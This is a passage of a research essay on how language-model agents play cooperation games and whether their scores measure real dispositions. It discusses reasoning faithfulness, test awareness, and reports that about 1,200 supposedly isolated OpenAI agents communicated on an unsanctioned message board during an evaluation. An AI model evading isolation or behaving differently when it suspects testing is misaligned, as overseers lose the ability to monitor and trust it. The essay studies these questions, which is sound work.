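| Opponent | Identified before reasoning | Identified after reasoning | Belief settled at |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 2% | 88% | 40% of the text |
| ALLD | 91% | 96% | 29% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 67% |
| GRIM | 10% | 21% | 82% |
| Tit for tat | 49% | 51% | 88% |

The model typically settled on a move much later, 98 per cent of the way through the text. For every opponent, changes in belief also predicted later changes in the choice of move better than the reverse. This counts against the view that the model chose at the start and used the rest of the text to justify that choice, as earlier studies had suggested other reasoning models do.

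In round 14 of a match against ALLC, the model repeated the prompt in its first ten sentences. It then wrote that the opponent had cooperated in almost every round, checked the history several times, and stated around sentence 34 that the opponent always cooperated. Within about five more sentences, it switched to defection.

An earlier change in the model's belief can predict a later change in its move without causing it. For example, both changes could result from rereading the history, even if the belief changes sooner. The questions also gave the model new information, because they listed five possible strategies that the game prompt had not mentioned. The model did not always need a correct belief to choose the best move, since it seldom recognised the Random strategy but usually defected against it, which is the best reply.

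Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested which sentences mattered by removing them one at a time, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, and measuring how much the model's predictions of the later words changed. They compared each change with the average for sentences the same distance apart, because nearby sentences affect each other more. Most of the sentences that mattered reviewed the history, formed a view of the opponent or compared payoffs.

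This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it concerns the effect of one sentence on the text after it. If three sentences say that the opponent always cooperates, removing any one may change little, though removing all three might reverse the move. The later sentences also stay in place and may still state the conclusion that the removed sentence supported. A more direct test of the move would be to delete a sentence, let the model write a new continuation and record its move.

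The model had the most difficulty identifying tit for tat. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where it finished with the wrong opponent, it had reached the right answer earlier. In one tenth-round example, the probability of tit for tat stayed close to 1 from about the fiftieth sentence to the sixty-seventh. The model then went back to an old defection in the history, and by the seventy-fifth sentence the probability had fallen almost to zero and the chance of defecting was rising.

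That example is a clear retraction, but the 94.6 per cent should be compared with a chance baseline. An answer that fluctuates among five options will often reach the right one by chance. For illustration, twenty independent guesses, each with a one-in-five chance of being right, would include at least one correct answer 99 per cent of the time, though the readings in a real trace are not independent. Counting how long the model held the right answer, or how often it passed through each wrong one, would show how many cases resemble the tenth-round example.

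The retractions matter because they can lower a player's score. The prompt gave a 70 per cent chance of another round. At that rate, a player stuck in mutual defection with tit for tat can expect about 3.3 more points if it keeps defecting and 7 if it switches to cooperation for good.

### Concepts the model did not write down

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also examined the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, and recorded the top twenty words at each point.

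In round 17 of a match against tit for tat, words such as "exploit" appeared in the lens 605 tokens before the model wrote one of them. Other groups of words, including ones about risk and hedging, appeared in the lens in many rounds but not in the text of those rounds. The researchers divided each text into segments, and words about punishment appeared in 68 to 74 per cent of segments against Random, tit for tat and GRIM, compared with 56 to 59 per cent against ALLC and ALLD.

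The written reasoning was therefore incomplete, but the unwritten concepts may not have influenced the model's choices. A list of twenty candidates at every point gives related words many chances to appear, and a prompt about opponents and payoffs makes words like "exploit" likely anyway. As a next experiment, Tirapongprasert and colleagues propose suppressing a group of concepts in the activations to see whether the model still becomes stuck on a wrong belief. They also caution that they studied one model of moderate size against opponents that could not adapt.

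### From reasoning to conclusion, and from conclusion to action

Wang's poker study separates two questions that people often combine under the term "faithfulness": whether an agent does what it says it will do, and whether its stated action follows from its reasoning.

Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner play Texas Hold'em. When he asked them to state their conclusion on a separate line beginning with "DECISION", their actions contradicted it in 0.7, 1.8 and 1.4 per cent of cases respectively. When he instead had a program search the ordinary text for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent contradiction rate was 26 per cent for Claude and 22 per cent for Gemini. Most of these apparent contradictions were parsing errors, often because the program picked out an option the model had only considered.

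To examine the agents' reasoning, Wang had them write down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call), a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 5 percentage points above them, and otherwise call. In one case, Claude estimated a 42 per cent chance of winning and pot odds of 16.7 per cent. The rule required a raise, but Claude decided to call because it considered the hand marginal.

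Claude made 653 fully readable decisions that differed from the reference strategy. In 218 of these, a third, its estimates were reasonable but it broke the rule it had just written. All but one of the 218 were too cautious, whereas random slips in arithmetic would have gone both ways. Telling Claude to apply the rule mechanically cut such decisions from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of the total. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely broke the rule, and its errors came mainly from poor estimates and close calls.

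Wang treats the rule as the agent's own, but the prompt supplied its exact wording. The rule is also crude for poker, since it requires a raise with many middling hands. Claude may have copied the rule as instructed and then acted on a different view of the hand, which it also stated. The results show that Claude did not follow the rule, but they are weaker evidence that it failed to follow its own reasoning.

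In the Prisoner's Dilemma too, it is useful to check separately whether a model's move matches its stated conclusion and whether that conclusion follows from its reasoning. In one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's examples, an OpenAI model wrote that the match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after any round, and that it would cooperate to build trust. Its move matched this conclusion, but the conclusion did not follow from the short horizon, at least for a player told to maximise its score. A study that compared only the last sentence with the move would have rated the reasoning as faithful.

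### Beliefs that models hold but do not report

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared what models reported about a game with what they could decode from the models' activations. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-player games, a card game and a game of hidden identities. For each hidden fact, such as an opponent's strategy or card, they trained a simple linear model to predict it from the activations. They also asked the language model about the fact in words.

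The decoded answers were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five tasks. In the repeated games, choosing the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. Llama's own play captured only 34 per cent of the possible improvement over random choice.

Information in a model's activations is not necessarily information the model uses, so this result does not establish that the models knew how to win and failed to act on it. As a check, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of program on the visible game record. It did far worse than the program trained on activations for most hidden facts, but nearly as well for an opponent's fixed strategy, which a player can estimate by counting past moves. The 95 per cent figure is based on beliefs about that strategy. The models did leave points unclaimed, but part of the information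 they failed to use may have been little more than a count of the opponent's past moves.

The researchers also altered the model's activations to push it towards a different belief. In the repeated games, this moved its choices in the expected direction in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the choices much more, but did not reliably raise the payoff.

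These models had to answer with a single letter and wrote no reasoning before their moves. The gap between belief and action may therefore be smaller when a model reasons in writing, as the model in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' study did. The study of these models still shows that a wrong answer to "what is your opponent doing?" is poor evidence that the model lacked the information. The researchers asked that question separately, so the answer belongs with requested explanations in a log, not with reasoning written before a move.

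### What stated reasoning is evidence for

Reasoning written before a move is good evidence of how the agent understood the rules and history. It can show that the agent misread a payoff or a past defection, an error that the move alone might hide. It is also good evidence of the agent's conclusion, provided the prompt asks for that on a separate line. The text is only a hypothesis about why the agent reached that conclusion, though some such hypotheses are easy to test.

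Suppose that before round 3 of the six-round match, A writes, "B is trying to exploit me, so I will defect." The table lists checks in order of how directly they test that reason.

| Check | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Compare the stated decision with the executed move | Whether A did what it had decided |
| Repeat the same prompt many times | Whether replies with this reason lead to defection more often, given the same history |
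| Ask for the move without reasoning | Whether writing anything makes a difference |
| Replace the reason with "B probably made a mistake", and let A finish | Whether this reason affects the move |

The last check changes only the stated reason and keeps the history the same. Changing B's move in round 2 would not test the reason's effect, because A might respond to the defection directly, regardless of the reason it wrote. The check also needs comparison edits, such as rewording the reason without changing its meaning, since any interruption might affect the model's behavior.

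Researchers cannot edit reasoning that a provider keeps hidden, so they need open models for this test. With closed models, they can still check whether behavior fits the stated reason. Suppose A says it cooperates because it expects B to retaliate if it defects. If that is the reason, A should cooperate less when B cannot see its moves or in the last round. If A cooperates just as often in those cases, expecting retaliation was at most part of the reason.

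## Whether a game score measures cooperation

A cooperated in half of its moves in the six-round match, but that rate depended on B's moves as well as A's tit-for-tat strategy, so it does not show that A tends to cooperate half the time.

Reports about language models encourage the same inference on a larger scale, that a model which cooperated in x per cent of rounds is disposed to cooperate to that degree. Whether the inference is right depends on construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the property it is named after. Testing the model against several opponents solves A's problem, but the model must also have understood the game, responded to the payoffs rather than the wording, and worked out its moves rather than recited a familiar answer. It must have been free to pursue something other than points, and its play must not depend on who it thinks its partner is.

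### Understanding the rules

A model that misreads the rules can produce any cooperation rate. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave eight models the comprehension test from an earlier experiment in which people played the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing either to pass or to end the game by taking three quarters of a pot and leaving the other player the rest. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. If nobody has taken after six turns, both players get nothing in one version and 140 points each in the other. By backward induction, the first player should take at once, getting 30 points and leaving the partner 10, although both could earn far more by passing.

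GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B each had less than a 23 per cent chance of answering the whole test correctly, while most of the other models scored above 97 per cent. One question asked what Player B receives if B passes at the second turn and A takes at the third. The answer is 30, a quarter of 120, but GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano almost always got it wrong.

Saponara and colleagues kept these three models in the study because they might still respond meaningfully to changes in the setup. The models' results show that plausible play is weak evidence of understanding. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B took the pot on most turns, which is the recommended move in game theory, and the researchers count them among the most rational players. When the researchers assigned the models the preferences of real participants, GPT-5.4 Mini came closer to human play than any other model in the version with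 the fair ending.

The researchers had switched off reasoning, so the models could not write out their working before answering. The same models might pass the test with reasoning switched on. But they also played the game without reasoning, so this was the right condition for the test. A model that passes when it can reason may still misunderstand the game when it plays without reasoning.

GPT-5.1 is a better candidate for a cooperative model. It was not one of the three models that failed, and in the version with the fair ending it chose to pass at every turn, including the last, where it earned 140 points by passing and would have earned 180 by taking the pot. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the pot from the third turn on.

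If a game measures a disposition, other measures of the same disposition should agree with it. Saponara and colleagues also gave the models a standard test of social value orientation, the weight a person gives to someone else's outcome. The test offers six sets of ways to divide points between oneself and another person, and converts the average amounts chosen into an angle:

angle = arctan((other's average − 50) / (own average − 50))

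Someone whose choices average 85 points for themselves and 85 for the other person scores 45°, which counts as cooperative. An average of 85 for themselves and 50 for the other person scores 0°, which counts as individualistic. The models' angles showed no detectable relation to their play in the centipede game. Eight models are too few to rule out a weak relation, but the angles were also unstable. Reversing the order of the options changed them, and GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own.

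### The same payoffs in different stories

A model may understand the payoffs and still choose its move based on the story around them. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) compared how three old models played when the prompt described a business meeting between chief executives and when it described friends aiming for a compromise. They read the cooperation rates off charts published by Lorè and Heydari instead of running the models themselves, so the figures are approximate. Each rate is based on 300 choices.

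The comparison covers four games. In snowdrift, a player does best by choosing the opposite of the partner's move. In the harmony game, a player does best by cooperating, whatever the partner does.

| Game | GPT-3.5, business → friends | GPT-4, business → friends | Llama 2, business → friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
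| Stag hunt | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Harmony | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

Misreading a chart by a few points could not produce a jump from 0 to 99 per cent. As a stress test, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also shrink every effect by 30 per cent, which reduces the average increase from about 44 points to 31. The 30 per cent is not an estimate of the error.

In the business story, GPT-4 never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and always cooperated in the harmony game, so it was responding to the payoffs. In the story about friends, it cooperated almost every time in all four games, and the payoffs hardly mattered. GPT-3.5 cooperated in only 9 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemma games in the business story, but this is poor evidence of selfishness because it also cooperated in only 19 per cent of harmony games, where cooperating would have earned it more points.

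The story about friends may have changed more than the setting, since "aiming for a compromise" gives the model a goal. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) made a smaller change in an experiment with people, who played the same Prisoner's Dilemma under the name "Wall Street Game" or "Community Game". Those who played the Community Game cooperated more. A name can be a hint about how others will play or what they expect, so a player who responds to it has not necessarily misunderstood the rules. For people as well as models, a cooperation rate measured under a single name is weak evidence of a general disposition.

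Two stories may not be representative, so it helps to see how cooperation rates vary across many. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write 6,000 stories, 100 for each combination of ten topics, three relationships (allies, enemies or neutral) and two settings (the real world or an imaginary one). Llama, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then chose a move in each story. The table shows how often they cooperated in some of the conditions.

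| Stories | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sporting events | 26% | 44% | 50% |
| US business | 30% | 38% | 43% |
| Global politics, 21st century | 75% | 74% | 70% |
| Neutral partners | 49% | 53% | 61% |
| Allies | 54% | 65% | 72% |

Comparisons between models can depend on which stories a researcher uses. GPT-4o cooperated nearly twice as often as Llama in sports stories, but slightly less often in stories about current global politics. Averages can also hide large effects. GPT-4o cooperated in 59 per cent of real-world stories and the same share of imaginary ones, but in stories about allies in the fifth century, its rate dropped from 98 per cent in the real world to 37 per cent in an imaginary one. Shifts in the opposite direction in other stories cancelled this out.

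These differences are harder to interpret than those in the previous table because the stories do not state the payoffs. In one story, the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank choose between strict and flexible loan conditions. If both choose strict conditions, they achieve moderate success. If only one chooses flexible conditions, that institution gains a short-term advantage in influence or reputation. A reader who prefers lasting success to brief influence is not tempted to defect, so for that reader the story is closer to a stag hunt.

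Writing a story with exactly the right incentives is difficult. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) asked paid workers and an early GPT-3 model to write Prisoner's Dilemma stories. Only 58 per cent of the workers' stories were usable, even after editing, and only 34 per cent of the model's. Checking the stories was also difficult, and judges accepted up to 85 per cent of those that did not fit the game. Newer models write better, but their stories still need to be checked. Chan and colleagues had writers explain why both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and why each side still gains by defecting whatever the other does. Those two conditions are enough to determine the order of the four payoffs.

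Unclear incentives probably do not explain all of Robinson and Burden's results. The models often recognised the structure of the game, and their choices varied just as much in stories they explicitly identified as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Option order and format

Robinson and Burden showed the models every story twice, with the cooperative move as option A and then as option B. Swapping the labels changed the decision in 15 per cent of cases for Llama and Claude and 21 per cent for GPT-4o. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. But in most of them, the model cooperated only when the cooperative option came first. GPT-4o's cooperation rate fell by more than 30 percentage points in five of the 60 combinations of topic, relationship and setting.

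Researchers can remove the bias from the overall rate by averaging over both orders, but they can't correct for it afterwards if they used only one. The format of the payoffs matters too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* states them in sentences rather than a table, because Akata and colleagues had found that sentences made the results less sensitive to format.

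Singh and colleagues noticed that instructions strongly influenced their models' play. They tried several prompts in a pilot study and kept the one with the most consistent results. This makes the reported figure more stable, but readers would need the results from all the pilot prompts to judge how much it depends on the prompt. Wording also affected play in the audit described under "Recording moves", where a plainer description of the same game made one model bluff more often.

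### Reciting a familiar answer

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may have learned what people say about it. It could then defect because people call that the rational move, or cooperate because they praise tit for tat, without using the payoffs it was given. Singh and colleagues' prompt makes the game easy to recognize, since it names the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and calls the moves "cooperate" and "defect".

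Tests of whether models can find a game's equilibrium provide some evidence that they recall solutions. According to *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that leading models choose equilibrium moves accurately in classic games. On two-by-two games in general, however, the paper reports a success rate of 34 per cent, which fell to 10 per cent when the prompt included solved examples. Examples should help a model that is calculating, so the drop suggests that the models copied the pattern of the examples, although longer prompts may also have confused them. Finding an equilibrium is also a different task from deciding whether to cooperate.

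Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models in their tournaments did not rely on memorisation. The models met unfamiliar opponents, some of which played partly at random, and the matches ended at unpredictable times, so no memorised sequence of moves would have worked. But a model could have learned from its training text that tit for tat does well, and it could follow that strategy against any opponent. Stronger evidence is that the models played differently depending on how likely the match was to end, which they would not have done if they were following a fixed rule of thumb.

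Leaving out the game's name is a sensible precaution, but the model may still recognise the game. The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* that calls the moves "Blue" and "Yellow" still shows the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the models Robinson and Burden tested often recognised the dilemma without seeing any numbers.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested and cooperate to make a good impression. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, found a few remarks in which a model commented on the setup. Their program restated the rules before every round, and Claude Sonnet 4 once complained of "the SEVENTH reminder about the game rules". It used the word "reminder" in 41 of the about 18,000 rounds they examined. These remarks are too rare to show an effect on play, and a model can notice a repeated message without suspecting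 a test.

None of the game studies described so far compares how often a model cooperates in a game it recognises and in an equivalent game it does not. None measures whether a model cooperates more when it suspects it is being tested, and many prompts would be unsuitable for measuring this because they announce the test. Saponara and colleagues' prompt, for example, tells the model that it is taking part in a behavioural experiment.

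### The instruction to maximise points

Many prompts give the agent a goal. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026) describes a repeated game with a 99 per cent chance of another round and sets the goal of maximising total long-run payoff. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) used a similar instruction for a single Prisoner's Dilemma: "Your objective is to maximize your total points." Eight of the nine models then defected almost every time.

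On the standard analysis, defecting is the only way to follow that instruction in a single round. The result therefore shows that the eight models understood the game and did as the prompt told them, but not what they would have done with a different aim or none. The ninth model, GPT-4o, chose more or less at random between the two moves. It may have cooperated because it was reluctant to exploit its partner, or because it followed the instruction badly.

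A good reply to this objection is that the instruction is what makes the game a dilemma. Unless something makes points its goal, a model gives up nothing by cooperating, and its cooperation is no more impressive than a person's generosity with play money.

The reply justifies the instruction for some purposes. If researchers want to know whether agents acting for self-interested users can still reach a good outcome, as in *CoopEval*, the instruction represents those users' interests. It also suits repeated games, where a player who wants points has to work out that cooperation can earn more of them. But when an agent plays selfishly after being told to, researchers can't infer that it is disposed to be selfish, because they have only measured whether it follows the instruction.

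The same models can look selfish or cooperative depending on the preferences in the prompt. Saponara and colleagues gave models the test answers of real participants, along with the resulting angle, and told them to act accordingly. In the curve they fitted to all the models together, the chance of taking the pot at the third turn in the fair-ending version is 78 per cent for an angle of 0° and 26 per cent for 45°.

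Comparing several instructions is better than relying on one, but the choice of instructions matters. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) compares three. The first is to maximise the final score, the second adds that the model should cooperate whenever possible, and the third invites it to mislead its opponent. All three begin with the score, so they do not show what a model does without being told to maximise anything. Instructions can also conflict. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* tells the model to maximise its points, but also that it is a human with limited ability to calculate. If the model then cooperates, it may be imitating a fallible person.

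Long and Teplica included a neutral prompt that gives only the rules. This comes closer to measuring a default, though words like "game" and "points" may still lead a model to try to win. Another option is to make the points matter without telling the agent to collect them. The prompt could say that each point is worth a pound to the person the agent represents, that the other agent's points are worth the same to someone else, and that the agent should use its own judgement. The model might not treat these stakes as real, but cooperation would have a stated cost, and an agent that defected would not be following an order.

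### Who the agent thinks it is playing

Kundu and colleagues kept the instruction to maximise points and, in one added sentence, told each model how similar its decision-making was to its partner's, as a score from 0 to 100 per cent. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each model made its choice ten times at each score. Six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B) always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent.

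This can be a way of maximising points. Suppose an agent treats the score as the probability, p, that its partner will make the same move, and expects the partner to defect otherwise. Cooperating then earns 2p on average, since the agent gets 2 if the partner also cooperates and nothing if it defects. Defecting earns 1, because the partner defects in either case. Cooperating is better when

2p > 1, or p > 1/2

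If the agent instead expects the partner to make the opposite move whenever they differ, defecting earns p + 3(1 − p), so cooperating is better only when p is above three quarters. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, the first more often. The six models reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent, roughly where these calculations place the switch from defecting to cooperating.

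Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory allows an agent to treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the choice matter. The choice doesn't influence the partner, so defection remains the better move however similar the two agents are. GPT-5.4 Mini tended to reason causally and defected at every score.

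One sentence raised six models' cooperation rates from 0 to 100 per cent, which matters when inferring a model's disposition from its score. The models' stated reasons also suggest that they had not become more concerned for their partners. According to a language model that coded the reasoning, they appealed to their own payoff at every level of similarity and seldom to the players' joint welfare. A model that cooperates only because it expects its partner to copy it is pursuing its own points, so its cooperation rate is not a sign of goodwill.

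In one condition, the prompt explained that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had assigned to each agent. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated it as noise, but sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 per cent. Wording mattered here too, since some models cooperated less when the prompt gave the same information as the percentage by which the agents differed.

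Real measurements of similarity gave equally varied results. Kundu and colleagues calculated how often pairs of models gave the same answers to a set of questions, then told the models the result. The same models playing the same game achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation when the questions were about moral choices, but less than 2 per cent when the questions came from a very hard academic exam, on which their answers seldom matched.

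Long and Teplica varied only whether the prompt described a model's partner as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as the model itself. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B, in a public goods game of twenty rounds. Each player received 10 points a round and could contribute any number of them to a pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each contributed point returned only 0.8 points to the contributor.

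The researchers then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts that did not ask for reasoning or remind the models each round whom they were playing. The table shows how many more or fewer points the models contributed per round when told they were playing themselves.

| Model | Both told to put the group first: original | Reworded | Both told to put themselves first: original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
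| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the original version, telling the models that their partner was a copy made all four less generous under the cooperative instruction and more generous under the selfish one. Long and Teplica suggest that models with the cooperative instruction may have become wary of a partner as capable as themselves. They also write that the changes persisted in a weaker form after the rewording. In these pairings, that holds for GPT-4o and Sonnet, but Llama's change reversed under both instructions and Qwen's reversed under the selfish one. Some of the smaller differences were not statistically significant.

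The effect of the partner's name thus depended on the instruction, and its size and sometimes its direction also depended on the rest of the procedure. When four real copies of Sonnet played together under the cooperative instruction, telling them they were playing with copies of themselves raised their contributions by up to 2.5 points, although the same information had slightly lowered contributions in the two-player game.

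### Controls

Each of these threats requires a separate control. The last column of the table lists results that would be evidence against interpreting the score as a disposition to cooperate.

| Threat | Control | Result that counts against the inference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the game | Ask what each player earns in several cases, with the same reasoning setting as in play | Wrong answers |
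| The wording decided the move | Use several stories and a plain description, with both option orders | The rate follows the story or the order |
| The agent ignored the payoffs | Add a game in which cooperating is best for the player, and one in which it benefits nobody | The rate stays the same |
| The agent recited an answer | Leave out the game's name and change the textbook numbers | The rate changes although the incentives do not |
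| The agent obeyed an instruction | Compare no stated goal, own points and joint points | The rate simply follows the instruction |
| The agent reacted to the partner's description | Describe the partner as a person, another AI, a copy, or not at all | The rate follows the description |

A public goods game can test whether a model cooperates even when cooperation benefits nobody. If the experimenter sets the multiplier to zero, whatever players contribute is lost, so a model that keeps contributing is responding to something other than the benefit of contributing. Huynh and colleagues run similar tests in their collective-risk game. They vary the size of the risk and check whether models choose actions that are worse for them whatever the other players do.

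Researchers can change the textbook numbers without changing the incentives. Multiplying the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 by 7 and adding 4 gives 39, 25, 11 and 4. The GRIM threshold is still (39 − 25)/(39 − 11), or 0.5, but the numbers no longer look like Axelrod's. A change in the cooperation rate could mean that the model had been reciting, but models also respond to the size of the numbers (see "Recording payoffs"). Testing several sets of unfamiliar payoffs, some small and some large, would help distinguish the two explanations.

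Combining these controls is better than varying one thing at a time. Long and Teplica would have missed the reversal in their first experiment if they had used only one instruction, and Robinson and Burden would have found no effect of imaginary settings on GPT-4o if they had looked only at the average. Three stories, two option orders, two sets of payoffs, three instructions and two descriptions of the partner make 72 versions of a game. Running 20 matches of each version takes 1,440 matches, fewer than Han and colleagues ran for each model. The researcher can then report the range of cooperation rates along with the average. A model whose rate stays between 60 and 70 per cent in all 72 versions has shown something like a disposition, at least within that game. If a model's rate ranges from 0 to 99 per cent, its average mostly reflects which versions the researcher chose to include.

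## Whether results carry over outside the game

A model whose cooperation rate stays between 60 and 70 per cent in every version of one game may still behave differently in another game or in deployment. External validity is whether a result holds outside the setting in which researchers obtained it, and for simple games it involves three separate inferences. The first is from one small game to another. For example, a researcher might infer that an agent that cooperates in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma will contribute in a public goods game. The second is from a small game to a richer simulation, such as inferring that the same agent will share water in a simulated village. The third is from a simulation to deployment, such as inferring that an agent that shares water in the village will deal fairly with other firms' agents when it books freight for a real company.

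The table lists what small games usually leave out and the inference that each omission threatens most.

| Left out | Inference most at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable agreements | One game to another | A binding contract can remove the temptation to defect |
| Negotiation | One game to another | Talk can change which outcome the players expect |
| Open-ended actions | Small game to simulation | An agent may help or harm others in ways that no listed move covers |
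| Uncertain payoffs | Small game to simulation | The agent has to work out what each outcome is worth |
| Institutions | Simulation to deployment | Courts, employers and regulators respond to what agents do |
| Power to change the rules | Simulation to deployment | Even a rich simulation normally fixes its own scoring |

Some of these effects are large, such as the gains from contracts in *CoopEval*. Other conduct cannot appear in a game with a fixed list of moves. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation.

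### People inside and outside the laboratory

Economists have studied the same problem in people for much longer. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that five things besides money influence behaviour in the laboratory: moral considerations, scrutiny, context, the kind of person who volunteers, and the size of the stakes. They write a person's utility as the sum of a moral part and a financial part:

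U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

A person's choice in a game can depend on the stakes, the strength of the social norm against the action, and the degree of scrutiny. If keeping all the money seems wrong, a person will keep less of it when someone is watching. An experimenter records every choice, so laboratory games should make people look more generous than they are in anonymous markets. The games can also make people look less generous than they are with relatives or close friends, since the participants are typically strangers and have less reason to be kind to each other.

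In List's 2006 experiment with sports-card dealers, laboratory results did not fully carry over to a real market. In the laboratory, dealers who received higher offers supplied better cards, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to make similar offers at a card show, where the dealers did not know they were being studied. There, higher offers brought little extra quality unless the buyer could have the card graded and might become a regular customer.

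Levitt and List conclude that the dealers' concern for others was weaker outside the laboratory. The result also supports the more specific claim that a general disposition to return favours did not carry over, but the dealers still responded to the prospect of future dealings and a damaged reputation, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

Besides scrutiny, differences between the games themselves may explain such gaps. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, cite experiments on gift exchange, in which an employer offers a wage and a worker chooses how much effort to make. Workers return favours more often in the laboratory than in the field, and the firm's wealth, the value of the worker's effort and the range of options open to the worker all helped to explain why. Experimenters can reproduce these differences in a laboratory.

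Even in very simple games, the available options affect how people play. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. People given 10 dollars often hand over a substantial part, but they give little when the rules also let them take up to 10 dollars from the other player. In another experiment, some people paid to avoid playing the game. An agent that has to choose between C and D can't opt out, so its cooperation rate doesn't measure whether it would have entered the situation.

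### Seven games and five favours

*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) compared the same people's behavior inside and outside games. In London, 363 participants came to a laboratory on three days of one week. On the second day, they played seven one-shot games, including dictator, trust and public goods games. On the third, they did an unrelated task and collected their £30 in notes and small change. On the way out, each participant encountered one of five staged situations, in which a research assistant asked for help carrying boxes, asked to borrow a phone, or collected money for a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research.

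These participants' decisions were fairly consistent across games but had little relation to what they did in the staged situations. Two thirds of the correlations between decisions in different games were statistically significant, and some exceeded 0.4. Only 1 of the 48 correlations between the games and the staged situations was significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the two or three that chance alone would produce on average. It linked the amount people sent in the trust game to their gifts to the children's charity, and Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez think it was probably a coincidence.

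However, the study was too small to rule out a weak relation. Only 44 to 73 people faced each situation, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.23 to 0.30 to be significant. The threshold was higher for decisions that only half of the participants made. Pooling the three requests for money gives a better test, with 180 people, but this also produced no significant correlation.

The published version of *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) added a meta-analysis of earlier studies. In those studies, 39.7 per cent of the correlations between behaviour in the laboratory and in the field were significant, and the average correlation was 0.14. A correlation of that size accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation between people, and a researcher would need about 400 participants in each situation to detect it reliably. This average may be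 too high, because researchers are more likely to publish a correlation than a failure to find one.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, showed how to make a game better at predicting behavior outside it. They used four versions of the dictator game, each more like a real request for a donation than the one before. A few days later, the participants passed a woman collecting for a charity in a university square.

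| Version of the game | Correlation with the later donation |
|---|---|
| Divide €5 with another participant | 0.21 |
| Divide €5 with a charity | 0.18 |
| Earn the €5 first, then divide it with a charity | 0.58 |
| Earn the money, then meet a collector with a bucket at the laboratory door | 0.65 |

The largest increase came from having people earn the money. But the last version nearly repeated the request made in the square, with a similar charity and almost the same wording. When the participants later received an email about volunteering, the added features did not make the game any better at predicting who showed interest. A test that closely copies one situation may therefore predict behaviour in that situation without measuring generosity in general.

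### From one game to another

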